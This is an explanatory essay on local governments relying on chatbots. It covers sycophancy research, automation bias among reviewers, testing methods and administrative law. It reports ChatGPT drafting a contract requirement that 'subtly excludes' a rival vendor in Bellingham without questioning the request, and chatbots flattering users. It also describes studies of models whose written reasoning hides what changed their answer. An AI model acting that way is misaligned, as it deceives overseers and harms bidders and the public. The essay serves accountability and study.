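There is evidence that people have this preference. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2023 that both human raters and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. In 2025 Myra Cheng of Stanford University and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving somebody. Participants in that study rated the flattering answers as better, so a provider that reduces sycophancy may be removing something its customers like.

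In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the chatbot excessively agreeable. The company said that new training signals, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. It promised to treat such behavior as a reason to block a launch. That August, it reported that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies to fewer than 6% of the test prompts designed to provoke them, down from 14.5%.

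That is a real improvement if it carries over to ordinary use, but OpenAI chose both the prompts and the scoring. A city's prompts also differ from those in a typical test of flattery. An official who asks for help with a staff report seldom states an opinion and seeks praise for it, but the task itself usually implies what the official prefers.

### Leading questions and vague criteria

A planner who asks a chatbot "Why would this bakery be bad for the neighborhood?" is assuming that it would be. The chatbot will usually give reasons, and each of them may be true. If a colleague asks why the bakery would be good, the two can write contradictory staff reports without either meaning to slant them.

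Asking a chatbot for one side is often proper. When Bellingham's mayor wanted to support the Lummi Nation's application for a state grant, her assistant asked ChatGPT to write the letter and added, according to HeraldNet, "Please include some facts about violence in native communities". A letter of support is meant to argue for something. The same kind of prompt becomes a problem when the result goes to a council as neutral analysis, because council members see only the facts the user requested.

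A vague criterion can also make answers vary. Suppose a city lets people run a business from home if it is "compatible with the neighborhood", and an official asks a chatbot whether a home bakery qualifies. The model has to decide what "compatible" means. It might discuss delivery vans in one run and the smell of bread in another, and reach different results, much as the models did with "no more extensive than is necessary". A vague criterion also makes it easier for a chatbot to give the answer the user seems to want, because it can do so without writing anything false. Federal staff used a similarly vague test in 2025 when they asked ChatGPT whether grants "relate at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

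The official could instead ask whether the bakery will have more than ten customers a day or any deliveries after 6 p.m. That question should get much more consistent answers. But the ten-customer and 6 p.m. limits are policy choices that someone at the city has to make before anyone types the prompt.

Text that an applicant supplies can influence a model as well, whether through flattering language or through instructions hidden in an attached file.

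### Bellingham's billing software

In Bellingham, Washington, a city of 97,000, an employee told ChatGPT which company should win a contract. In *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract*, Sanford (2026) reconstructed the episode from chat logs. He didn't name the employee, who had not been found responsible for wrongdoing.

In January 2025 the employee took charge of replacing the software that handles more than 400,000 utility bill payments a year. Staff from several departments watched demonstrations by five companies and picked two favorites, VertexOne of Houston and Origin SmartCity. After another round of demonstrations, the employee wrote to a colleague that VertexOne "was by far everyone's strong preference" for its technology.

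State law generally requires a city to invite competing bids through a request for proposals. The employee thought this pointless and wrote in a draft email to the purchasing manager that it would only mean "jumping through hoops". Asked to make the line more respectful, ChatGPT rewrote it to acknowledge the importance of proper process and then ask whether a request for proposals was truly necessary. The employee also asked about using a contract that Kent, another Washington city, was drafting with VertexOne. The purchasing manager replied that this wasn't possible and that Bellingham would have to follow its normal procedure.

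On March 13 the employee gave ChatGPT an old request for proposals as a model and had it draft a new one. The employee then moved on to the requirements matrix, a long checklist that every bidder had to fill in, and asked for one or more requirements "that would favor VertexOne over Origin Smart City".

ChatGPT returned five requirements, two of which went into the final matrix word for word. One was for fully managed services on a cloud-based system, and the other was for a long-term support plan and at least 10 years of financial viability. ChatGPT's explanations for the requirements were partly guesswork. According to the output, Origin "may focus more" on other smart-city products than on billing, which "may create uncertainties" about long-term support. Nothing in the conversation shows that anyone had looked at Origin's finances.

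The employee then asked for a requirement that the product not be built on another company's platform. ChatGPT had mentioned earlier that part of Origin's product used third-party software. In a follow-up prompt, the employee asked ChatGPT to "tailor this requirement to exclude origin smart city without explicitly saying so". ChatGPT produced a version that it said "subtly excludes" Origin, and offered further refinements. According to Sanford, it never questioned why a government employee would want this. The requirement appeared verbatim in the final matrix.

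This goes further than flattery, which misleads the person who asked by telling them that a weak plan is strong. Here the employee knew what the requirement was for, but its neutral wording could mislead the other companies and perhaps the rest of the selection committee. Running the prompt five times and taking the most common answer wouldn't have helped, because every run would have had the same instruction.

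At least 16 of the matrix's 350 requirements matched ChatGPT's output word for word. The employee was in a hurry to get the documents to the purchasing department. ChatGPT also drafted the request for colleagues to check the documents and give "essential feedback rather than minor revisions", and the employee sent it nearly unchanged.

The city accepted bids for 13 days, the legal minimum, and received 13. The employee sat on the committee that scored them.

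| | VertexOne | Origin SmartCity |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost over five years | $2.5 million | $1.45 million |
| Combined score | 275 | 190 |

Every committee member gave VertexOne full marks in every category except cost. Several other companies had bid under $1 million. The mayor, Kim Lund, approved a five-year, $2.7 million contract with VertexOne on June 17.

It isn't clear that ChatGPT's text changed the result. The staff preferred VertexOne before the matrix existed and might have given it the same marks on any checklist. Origin still bid and came second, despite the requirement written to exclude it. But any company that decided not to bid because of the platform requirement wouldn't appear in the scores.

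Andrew Hamilton, a lawyer who specializes in procurement fraud, called the exchanges a "major red flag", though he said he couldn't reach a legal conclusion without all the facts. He thinks it makes no difference whether an official writes a slanted requirement with or without AI, but he had not heard of anyone using a chatbot for this. ChatGPT supplied, on request, a neutral-sounding requirement that one competitor couldn't meet, which an employee working alone would have needed enough technical knowledge to find.

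The chatbot log also preserved the request. Hamilton said intent is usually hard to prove in such cases because officials have discretion over requirements and slanted requirements tend to be highly technical. Most cases come to light through a whistleblower. In Bellingham, the employee had typed the purpose into the log, which a reporter could obtain under the public records law.

The city hired an independent investigator after the reporters asked for comment in December 2025. Lund said that there was "more context than what's available at face value", and that using AI to get around the purchasing rules was unacceptable whatever the investigation found. She expected the investigation to finish in early 2026. Cascade PBS's *Stories on city employees’ AI use in WA leads to impact nationwide*, a later television interview with Sanford, mentions the investigation but no result. Sanford said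 in the interview that Bellingham's chatbot records showed that the city's policy on how employees may use AI was also written with AI.

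## What human review and testing catch, and what they miss

The Bellingham employee asked colleagues to look over the bidding documents before they went out, but the requirement written to exclude Origin stayed in. Kingsland's city manager said that people review every ordinance there. Most city rules on chatbots also rely on a person reading the answer before it affects anyone. This protects people only to the extent that the reader catches errors, and researchers have measured how many errors readers catch in a few settings similar to city work.

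### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Researchers studied it in aviation long before chatbots existed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms, in which users either overlook a problem that the system failed to flag or act on its wrong advice. A permit clerk might miss a creek overlay that the chatbot left out, or approve a garage at 5 feet because the chatbot gave that figure.

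Reviewers skip checks partly out of laziness, but also because checking takes attention, which is limited. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, covering aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people skipped independent checks most often when they had a lot else to think about. The 2026 paper adds that a language model's advice seems more credible because it comes with a fluent explanation.

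The safety report cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort, and also when they had a favorable view of AI. If a city's software lets a clerk accept a recommendation with one click but requires a written memo to reject it, the clerk will probably reject fewer recommendations.

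In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the West Point military academy followed wrong AI advice on an identification task about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for members of the public. The two groups differ in many ways besides training, so the comparison doesn't show that a training course would lower the public's rate to the cadets'.

Automation bias also depends on the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the subject and were guessing, for example, whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did something close to their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. City officials reviewing permits are more like these experts, so experiments on working staff are the most relevant evidence.

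### 125 caseworkers and a chatbot that was sometimes wrong

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food stamps. The caseworkers had about four years' experience on average, and each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's rules, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of traveling to a medical appointment.

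The 31 caseworkers in the control group worked without a chatbot and answered 49% of the questions correctly. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong, so each caseworker's chatbot had a known accuracy between 53% and 100%.

On average, the chatbots' suggestions made caseworkers much more accurate. Caseworkers with the best chatbots (96% to 100% accurate) got 76% right, a gain of 27 percentage points, and those with the worst (53% to 73% accurate) still got 57% right. This is some of the best evidence that a language model can make public-service work more accurate.

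Wrong suggestions, however, made caseworkers less accurate. On the 35 questions for which at least some participants saw a wrong suggestion, caseworkers without a chatbot got 38% right, and a wrong suggestion lowered that by 18 points. Four of these questions were easy, meaning that at least three quarters of the caseworkers without a chatbot answered them correctly. On those, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two thirds. The exact size of the drop is uncertain with so few questions, but many caseworkers evidently gave up an answer they would have found on their own.

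Caseworkers couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between their chatbot's accuracy and their estimate of it was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship. They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, with no significant difference between users of good and bad chatbots. Even with a chatbot that was never wrong, they got only 65% of the hard questions right, because they rejected correct advice.

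Gosciak and colleagues asked participants not to look anything up, so the experiment measured whether people could spot errors from memory. A clerk with the zoning code open should do better. But 37% of participants failed a check of whether they were reading the instructions closely, and the researchers kept them in the main results because real caseworkers are distracted too.

The chatbot that inspired the study, built by the company Nava, got 85% of the multiple-choice questions right. The researchers also asked it a subset of them as open questions, and it got 76% of those right. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a later part of the evaluation, a 14-week pilot in real offices, during which use of the chatbot tended to decline.

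### How 50 errors become 39

An invented example shows what imperfect review does to a city's decisions. A chatbot processes 1,000 applications and gets 50 wrong. An official reviews them all and catches 60% of the errors, which leaves 20. The official also overturns 2% of the 950 sound decisions by mistake, which adds 19. After review,

50 × 0.4 + 950 × 0.02 = 20 + 19 = 39

decisions are wrong. The reviewer looks quite good on paper, with a false alarm rate of only 2%, but sound decisions outnumber wrong ones so heavily that the false alarms do almost as much harm as the missed errors. Nineteen applicants would have got the right decision if nobody had reviewed it.

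Whether review helps at all depends on three rates: the share of decisions that are wrong (e), the share of those that the reviewer catches (c), and the share of sound decisions that the reviewer spoils (f). Review lowers the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f

If the chatbot makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions and the reviewer catches 60% of them, review stops helping once the reviewer makes more than about 3.2% of the correct decisions wrong. Review can also become harmful if the chatbot improves. If the chatbot made only 20 errors in 1,000, the same reviewer would miss 8 and add about 20, leaving 28 errors instead of the 20 there would be without review.

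That calculation is a weak argument for removing the reviewer. The city could have a second person confirm each refusal, which would remove many false alarms. The calculation also counts all errors equally, but an applicant who wrongly loses a permit knows about it and can appeal, while a neighbor may not learn of a wrongly approved garage until construction starts. Finally, the calculation assumes that the reviewer's catch rate stays at 60%, although people may well read less carefully after 200 good answers in a row.

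### What a reviewer needs

Reviewing 1,000 decisions at ten minutes each takes about 167 hours, or a month of full-time work for one person. A city that bought the chatbot to save that time has a reason to shorten the review. Deadlines can also shorten it, as they did with the source check in Tromsø.

The reviewer also has to know enough to notice when an answer looks wrong. A planner who expects a setback of 10 feet near a creek will question an answer of 6, but someone new to the office has nothing to compare it with. Writing down an expected answer before reading the chatbot's would be an easy precaution, since reviewers are less easily swayed by a suggestion that contradicts what they have already written.

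Reviewers need access to the underlying documents because the output doesn't show what the model left out. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, found that language models could help trace themes through a family's file but couldn't correctly identify which case notes related to the family's goals, especially in complicated cases. A supervisor who read only the notes the model selected would miss any relevant ones it left out.

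Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to reject the chatbot's decisions, and the city needs a record of those rejections. In the example above, the official rejected 49 decisions, of which 30 were wrong and 19 were sound. If the log for a similar batch showed only two rejections, either the chatbot was much better than anyone thought or the official was approving its answers without checking them. To help find out which, a second person could work out 50 of the approved decisions from scratch.

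### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that requiring human oversight can also do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggested that people can't do the checking these policies ask of them. Second, an agency can adopt a faulty or controversial tool without fixing it, because the policies assume that a human will stop the errors. When the human doesn't, the vendor and the agency can blame that person.

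Suppose a permit chatbot often gets corner lots wrong. A council that knew this might refuse to buy it. If the vendor adds that a planner will review every answer, the council may feel comfortable approving the purchase, even though the planner has only two minutes per file. The errors remain, and the planner can now be blamed for them. Green still says that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" (quoted by Hindi, 2025, in *Green*).

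Before an agency adopts a tool, he would require it to show that the tool suits the decision at all and that evidence supports the kind of review the agency proposes. The public would then have to review and approve this justification.

Green wrote before ChatGPT existed, and some later evidence is more favorable to reviewers. Automation bias seems weaker among experts doing their own work, and the Los Angeles caseworkers did better even with mediocre chatbots. But those caseworkers could not tell which suggestions to trust, and oversight rules depend on reviewers being able to do so. A defender of the rules can also point out that 39 errors are better than 50. Green could accept this and still object to a city that promises review without knowing its own rates. The reviewer in the example is useful only because the three rates happen to be favorable, and hardly any city has measured them.

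### Why the chatbot's reasons may not help

A reviewer short of time may read the chatbot's reasons instead of the case file. A reasoning model writes out steps before it answers. Researchers call these steps its "chain of thought", and call them "faithful" if they accurately reflect what produced the answer.

In the usual test of a model's written reasoning, a researcher asks a question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer and its reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the reasoning has left out what changed the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the typical failure as one in which the answer changes to match the hint while the written reasoning stays nearly the same.

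*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in a 2025 Anthropic study, the reasoning of models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 was faithful as little as 25% of the time for some kinds of hint. Newer models have since replaced both. The paper also distinguishes the chain of thought from the final answer, because a model can mention a hint in its chain of thought but omit it from the answer, which is all many users read. Researchers disagree about what should count as faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful only if it gives the hint as a reason for the answer, rather than just mentioning it.

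A permit file might begin with a forwarded email in which the planning director calls the applicant's project exciting. The chatbot recommends approval and cites the lot's width and the parking. Both reasons may be true, in which case a reviewer who checks them will find nothing wrong. To learn whether the email affected the recommendation, someone has to delete it and run the prompt again, preferably several times.

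A chatbot's explanation can justify a decision even if it doesn't describe how the model reached it. If the lot is wide enough and the rule requires nothing else, the permit is sound regardless of what led the model to approve it. People don't always know why they decided something either. A reviewer should therefore treat the chatbot's reasons as claims to check against the file. Even if they are correct, they don't rule out some other influence, such as the applicant's name or the way a clerk phrased the question.

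*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had 20 model set-ups decide legal disputes, and occasionally a model's choice of winner contradicted the reasoning just above it. A careful reader would catch that mismatch, but it would go unnoticed if software copied only the last line into a database.

Current models can also identify a problem and then leave it unsolved. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) asked them to build a tool for predicting risk in child welfare cases, where the difficulty is deciding what the tool should predict. Without a hint, GPT-6 Astra mentioned this difficulty in 28 of 30 runs but solved it in none. Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned it in 29 runs and also solved it in none, while Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned it in all 30 and solved it in 24. When the prompt supplied the relevant context, each of the five models tested solved it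 in all 30 runs. The study rated nearly all of the models' descriptions of their own work as faithful, so a reviewer could read an accurate description and still wrongly assume that the model had fixed a problem it mentioned.

### Chatbots that check chatbots

If human reviewers are slow and inattentive, a city might have a second chatbot check the first. This costs little and can catch slips, but the second chatbot has weaknesses similar to a human reviewer's. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a false claim from an earlier screening could change an AI reviewer's verdict even though the reviewer could inspect the evidence. Instructing the reviewer to disregard such claims was an imperfect solution because it also removed valid corrections.

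The checker also depends on the documents it checks against. If a city forgot to add last year's zoning amendment to its collection, both chatbots could accept the old rule as current.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. The models did well enough on the knowledge test, but none passed the written part, and models that graded the written answers often disagreed with the official examiners. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might pass.

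Agreement between two chatbots is weaker evidence that a decision is right than agreement between two officials. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which had models and people fill gaps in legal texts, found much more disagreement among the people than among the models, even across different model families. The models' agreement is welcome if their shared answer is right, but a second opinion is useful mainly when it could have differed from the first.

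### Officials without a chatbot

Chatbots' errors need to be compared with those of the people they would help or replace, whose decisions are unreliable in some areas. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, cite estimates that 20% to 40% of decisions in the federal workers' compensation system and 44% of food stamp denials are wrong. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes extreme differences between judges in asylum cases that courts had assigned at random. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme describe how Judge James Shull settled a hard child custody question by tossing a coin.

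Magesh and colleagues ran one of the most careful comparisons so far, with Colorado's labor department. When someone claims unemployment benefits, an official often has to send further questions to the worker or former employer. The researchers trained a small open model on past claims to suggest topics and draft these questions. Eight officials worked through old claims, with the tool in one week and without it in the next, and produced 788 drafts. Quality reviewers compared the drafts in pairs without knowing where they came from.

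All eight officials called the tool useful, although it saved them an average of only four seconds per draft, which was not statistically significant. The reviewers saw no clear difference in quality. The drafts got slightly longer, from 3.8 questions to 4.3.

The reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questions the department had actually sent in 54% of comparisons, and preferred the old questions in 31%. But drafts that officials wrote without the tool during the trial also beat the old questions, by 56% to 26%. Without that second comparison, the tool would have appeared to be a success. The officials may have been better than average, taken more care because researchers were watching, or had no backlog waiting. Since a real office does have a backlog, the tool might help more there than it did in the trial.

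One sign of greater consistency came from two officials whose unaided drafts had been weaker than their colleagues'. They said the tool often helped them find new topics, and the gap disappeared when they used it. Two people are too few to base a policy on, but a city with many new hires would want to know whether the result holds.

The strongest evidence on speed comes from a trial in Pakistan. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in 118 courts into three groups. One got a custom assistant called JudgeGPT and training in its use, one got the assistant with general training, and one got only the general training. According to Telkom University's *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), the assistant with appropriate training raised the number of cases resolved by 6.3%, with no obvious drop in the quality of judgments.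 Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 residents, and the judges have no support staff, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*. A well-staffed city attorney's office may have less to gain, and a general-purpose chatbot might do worse than JudgeGPT, which was built for these courts.

A fair comparison has to include officials alone, the chatbot alone, and officials using the chatbot, all under a normal workload. It should measure all three against independently established answers, count wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals separately, and include the time people spend checking and correcting. User satisfaction can't replace these measures, as Colorado shows.

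It should also record how the errors cluster. Lael Keiser of the University of Missouri told KBIA, a public radio station, that individuals' mistakes tend to be isolated, whereas a model's mistake can affect many people very quickly. When ten clerks each misread a different rule, the harm is scattered and a colleague probably knows the correct reading. But if all ten rely on a chatbot that misreads one rule, every applicant under that rule gets the same wrong answer.

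### A test before the city relies on a chatbot

A city that wanted to use a chatbot for home-business permits could test it on 300 past applications. Because the old decisions may be wrong, two experienced officials would decide each application again under current law, without seeing each other's answers. Similarly, two experts confirmed every answer in Gosciak's set of 770 questions. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* is another example, with 459 food stamp scenarios and expected answers that policy experts validated. Cases where the two officials disagree would go on a separate list, because the chatbot's answers to them can't be marked simply right or wrong.

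Preparing a reliable answer key for a test is slow, and it can fail. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a paper on models that check whether documents are up to date, began with a test on India's rules for rooftop solar panels. The researchers left that test's results out of their main findings because the answer key hadn't passed their quality checks.

The city then holds the model version, the instructions and the supplied documents constant. It removes anything in the old files that reveals the result, such as a later letter about an appeal. If it runs each application five times in each of three wordings, for 4,500 runs in total, it can count the applications whose recommendation changes by chance or with the wording. Staff open every source the chatbot cites and check that it exists, is current and supports the claim.

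Even if the chatbot gets all 300 applications right, its true error rate could be as high as 1%, or ten applicants in every 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. Results for smaller groups are much less precise. Suppose 30 of the applications came from people who wrote in Spanish, and the chatbot got three of them wrong. That is an error rate of 10%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. The city would need to test more applications in Spanish before it could say whether the chatbot treats these applicants worse.

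The reviewers also need to be tested. The city can insert known errors into some of the drafts, then count how many errors the reviewers catch and how many sound drafts they reject. This would replace the invented 60% and 2% with real figures. The city should tell staff beforehand that it will do this occasionally, because that is fair and may keep them alert. The council should decide what error rate it will accept before anyone sees the results.

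After launch, the city keeps the logs and repeats the test whenever the model changes. Changes are easier to detect with a dated version of the model than with the ordinary ChatGPT website.

This kind of testing works only for decisions that a city makes many times. There is no set of 300 past data center ordinances with correct answers, so Kingsland could not have tested ChatGPT this way before asking it for one. For a one-off law, a city has to rely on experts, public hearings and a line-by-line reading of the draft.

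### City rules on staff use

In September 2026, the board of aldermen in Centralia, Missouri, unanimously passed an ordinance on AI. According to KBIA's *'An extra layer of protection'*, staff must be able to verify the accuracy of anything AI generates for them. Supervisors set limits on their employees' use of AI, and employees who exceed them can be disciplined or fired. The ordinance also restricts what confidential information staff may enter into AI tools and requires a supervisor's written permission for AI-generated images, audio and video.

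That puts Centralia ahead of many places. KBIA cites a survey by Tyler Technologies, a government software vendor, in which only a third of public sector leaders had a defined AI policy. Coates' Canons' *Developing and Updating AI Use Policies* (2026), from the University of North Carolina's School of Government, also finds that many local governments still have none.

Other cities have similar rules but differ in who they cover. A policy in Olympia, Washington, applies to employees and volunteers, while City of Covington's *Covington AI policy* (2025) extends to elected officials, boards and commissions. The wider scope matters because a council member or mayor with a private ChatGPT account can shape a binding decision without any supervisor knowing. An Ohio policy described in Dayton Daily News' *AI in the workplace* requires employees to verify AI output before relying on it and to keep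 it under the city's public records rules. Those records come closer to the logs an appeals board would need.

Centralia's duty to verify covers only one part of the test described above, the accuracy of an individual output. According to KBIA, the ordinance doesn't require trials on past cases, repeated runs or a count of the errors that reviewers catch. Centralia's staff use AI for tasks such as writing Facebook posts, and expecting a small city to run 4,500 trials for that would be unreasonable. But the same verification rule would offer little protection if the city began to use a chatbot for permits.

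"Verify" can also mean very different things to different employees. One might open the ordinance, check its date and call the water department. Another might reread the answer and decide it sounds right, or ask the chatbot whether it is sure. Training could make these checks more consistent. The city council in Eureka, California, approved a stricter policy, but the finance director said training requirements would stay broad for now because the courses were still in development, Government Technology reported.

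No published study appears to have measured whether such rules reduce errors. The available evidence from individual cities isn't encouraging. Everett has a labeling rule, but reporters found no labels in the records they reviewed. Lexington, Kentucky, did revisit its policy after some months of use, when a council committee reviewed it in mid-2026 (McGary, 2026, *Lexington council members review city's AI work policies*). Such a review would be more informative if staff gave the committee a sample of AI-assisted documents and the number of errors they had found in it.

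## Whether a decision made with a chatbot is legally valid

Centralia can fire an employee who breaks its ordinance on AI, but a permit that the employee issued may still be valid. Courts don't void a decision just because an official used a chatbot or a search engine. In judicial review, a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully by examining who made the decision, whether they followed the required steps and whether they respected the rights of the people affected. The court can void an unlawful decision but usually awards no damages.

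Somebody also has to sue in time. The deadline is often 30 days for zoning decisions in American states and six weeks for planning decisions in England. A resident who learns from a newspaper a year later that a chatbot decided their case may be too late.

### Who had the power to decide

Subdelegation is when someone given a legal power passes it on to another person or thing. An official whose power involves judgment generally can't subdelegate it unless a law allows it. In England, section 101 of the Local Government Act 1972 lets a council act through a committee, a subcommittee, an officer or another local authority. The list doesn't include software. In the United States, state statutes and city charters similarly name the boards and officers who may make decisions.

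The rule is looser for tasks that need no judgment. If an ordinance grants a permit to anyone whose lot is at least 50 feet wide, a program that checks the width is only applying a choice the council has already made. But if the ordinance requires a home business to be "compatible with the neighborhood," whoever applies those words makes part of the decision.

American courts have also struck down city laws that handed such choices to private parties. In *Eubank v. City of Richmond* (1912), the US Supreme Court voided an ordinance that let the owners of two thirds of the property on a street set a building line for everyone else. Those owners had no standard to follow and could act in their own interest. The comparison isn't exact, because a chatbot has no property of its own at stake. But an ordinance that gave permits to whomever ChatGPT approved would also lack a standard, and OpenAI could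 change the results with an update.

Subdelegation is a weaker argument against an ordinance that a chatbot merely drafted. Council members can take a text from a lobbyist, a constituent or a neighboring county, and it becomes law because they vote for it. American courts rarely ask how carefully members read it. A law like Porto Alegre's on water meters probably wouldn't fail on this ground in the United States. The same goes for most votes that Victor Miller might have cast as mayor on VIC's instructions. A vote on one resident's permit appeal would have been more open to challenge, because council members then act more like judges and have to weigh the evidence in front of them.

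### Whether an official actually decided

An official can formally hold a power while someone else in effect makes the decisions. In *H. Lavender and Son v. Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), an English minister had refused permission to dig gravel from good farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. An official who signs whatever a chatbot recommends risks having those decisions quashed for the same reason.

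A similar American rule comes from *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a case about prices at the Kansas City stockyards, in which the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear." The decision-maker can miss the hearing and have assistants sift and analyze the evidence, but must then consider that evidence before deciding. A zoning board member could probably use a chatbot's summary of a file on the same terms, unless the summary left out something important, such as a neighbor's objection.

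It is difficult to prove that nobody exercised judgment. An applicant normally sees a signed letter and can't tell how much thought went into it. When the stockyards dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, the justices disapproved of questioning the official about how he had reached his decision, and American courts still allow such questioning only in unusual cases.

Requiring human judgment doesn't always help the resident. In 2014 the Australian tax office sent a taxpayer named Pintarich a letter that a computer had produced from a template after an officer entered some details. It said he could settle his debt, interest included, for about A$839,000, and he paid. The tax office later demanded more interest, saying it had never decided to waive any. In *Pintarich v. Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of three federal appeal judges agreed, holding that a decision requires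 a mental process of reaching a conclusion as well as an outward expression of it, and that the letter alone wasn't enough. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal concept of a decision has to reflect how governments now make them.

Under the majority's reasoning, a city could later deny that it had granted a permit if its chatbot sent a homeowner an approval that no official had considered. Some Australian statutes, including the Migration Act, avoid this problem by treating a computer's decision as the responsible official's own.

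### An award built on invented authorities

In the Quebec case ARIHQ (2026 QCCS 1360), invented sources provided the evidence that is usually missing. An association of residential care providers and a Montreal health authority had taken a dispute to private arbitration, so the decision-maker was not a public official. Paul Daly, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, analyzes the ruling in *You Couldn’t Make it Up*, published on Administrative Law Matters.

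None of the scholarly articles and judgments the arbitrator relied on in his reasons exist, and they were central to his legal analysis. Justice Sheehan of Quebec's Superior Court quashed the award because AI had generated significant portions of it. Daly calls it a basic case of subdelegation because the parties had chosen this arbitrator and could expect the decision to be his. The judge accepted that clerks and colleagues may help with drafting, as long as the appointed person makes the decision.

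The court acknowledged that it might not have to quash a decision if the errors were peripheral. Suppose a zoning board refuses an exception because the owner has room to build without one, and also cites an invented article about suburban trees. If the measurements are right, the refusal could stand. A court would be much more likely to quash it if the invented article were the board's only authority for what "unnecessary hardship" means.

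According to Daly, invented sources or other signs of AI use can also justify breaking the usual secrecy of deliberations. A court could then require the decision-maker to explain how they used the chatbot and hand over the prompts. He expects harder cases when a decision-maker copies from one side's submissions, as Canadian law permits, and those submissions contain a chatbot's errors. The decision-maker may then have thought carefully about the dispute but still signed a decision containing an invented citation.

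A chatbot's decision is harder to detect when it cites only genuine judgments, because a court may see no reason to ask for the prompts. As models invent fewer citations, this evidence of chatbot use will become rarer, even if officials rely on chatbots more.

Daly describes himself as increasingly bullish about chatbots, and he asked Claude to comment on a draft of his post. He thinks chatbots can help officials give reasons for their decisions that are better justified, more transparent and easier to understand than those they would write alone. This is plausible for an official who has a sound reason but explains it badly.

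But the reasons a chatbot writes may not be the official's own. In a 2019 case about the US census, the Supreme Court wrote that federal agencies must offer "genuine justifications for important decisions," which courts and the public can examine. Officials could keep much of the benefit Daly describes if they wrote down their actual reasons first and used the chatbot only to make them clearer. For tribunals that want to avoid the arbitrator's mistake, Daly suggests either banning generative AI, if necessary by giving decision-makers computers that can't access it, or using an internal system that marks the text it generates.

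### Hearings and reasons

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a fair procedure before a government takes away someone's property or liberty. Two Supreme Court cases from Denver show when this includes a hearing. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city charged individual owners for paving a street after letting them object only in writing, and the Court held that they were entitled to a hearing where they could present arguments and evidence. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the state raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%, and the Court held that owners were not entitled to individual hearings because the order applied to all of them.

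Most ordinances are like the second case, so the Constitution doesn't usually require a hearing for them. State law often does, as it did for Kingsland's data center rules.

An official who holds a hearing to decide an individual's case must be open to what is said there. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case brought by welfare recipients, the Supreme Court held that New York City had to offer them a hearing before stopping their benefits. The Court also required the official to base the decision on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing, and to state the reasons and evidence for it. A city would have trouble meeting this standard if its official followed a chatbot's recommendation that drew on files the recipient had never seen.

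When a city gives its reasons can also affect whether its decision is valid. After the city council in Roswell, Georgia, refused to let T-Mobile build a cell tower disguised as a pine tree, the city sent a letter that gave no reasons. It published detailed minutes 26 days later. A federal telecommunications law requires refusals to be in writing, and in *T-Mobile South v. City of Roswell* (2015) the Supreme Court held that the city must provide its reasons at essentially the same time as the refusal. This rule covers only decisions about wireless facilities, but courts in other areas of law also distrust explanations that appear after a lawsuit starts. They would probably be just as wary of reasons that a city got from a chatbot months after refusing a permit.

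The person affected by a decision must also be able to test the reason for it. Houston's school district evaluated teachers partly with scores from a private company's statistical model, which estimated how much each teacher had improved students' test results. The company treated the software as a trade secret, so teachers couldn't reproduce their scores. The district told them it couldn't correct one teacher's data without rerunning the whole analysis, which was expensive and might change everyone else's scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check scores that could lead to their dismissal. He rejected their other claims, and the parties settled before trial.

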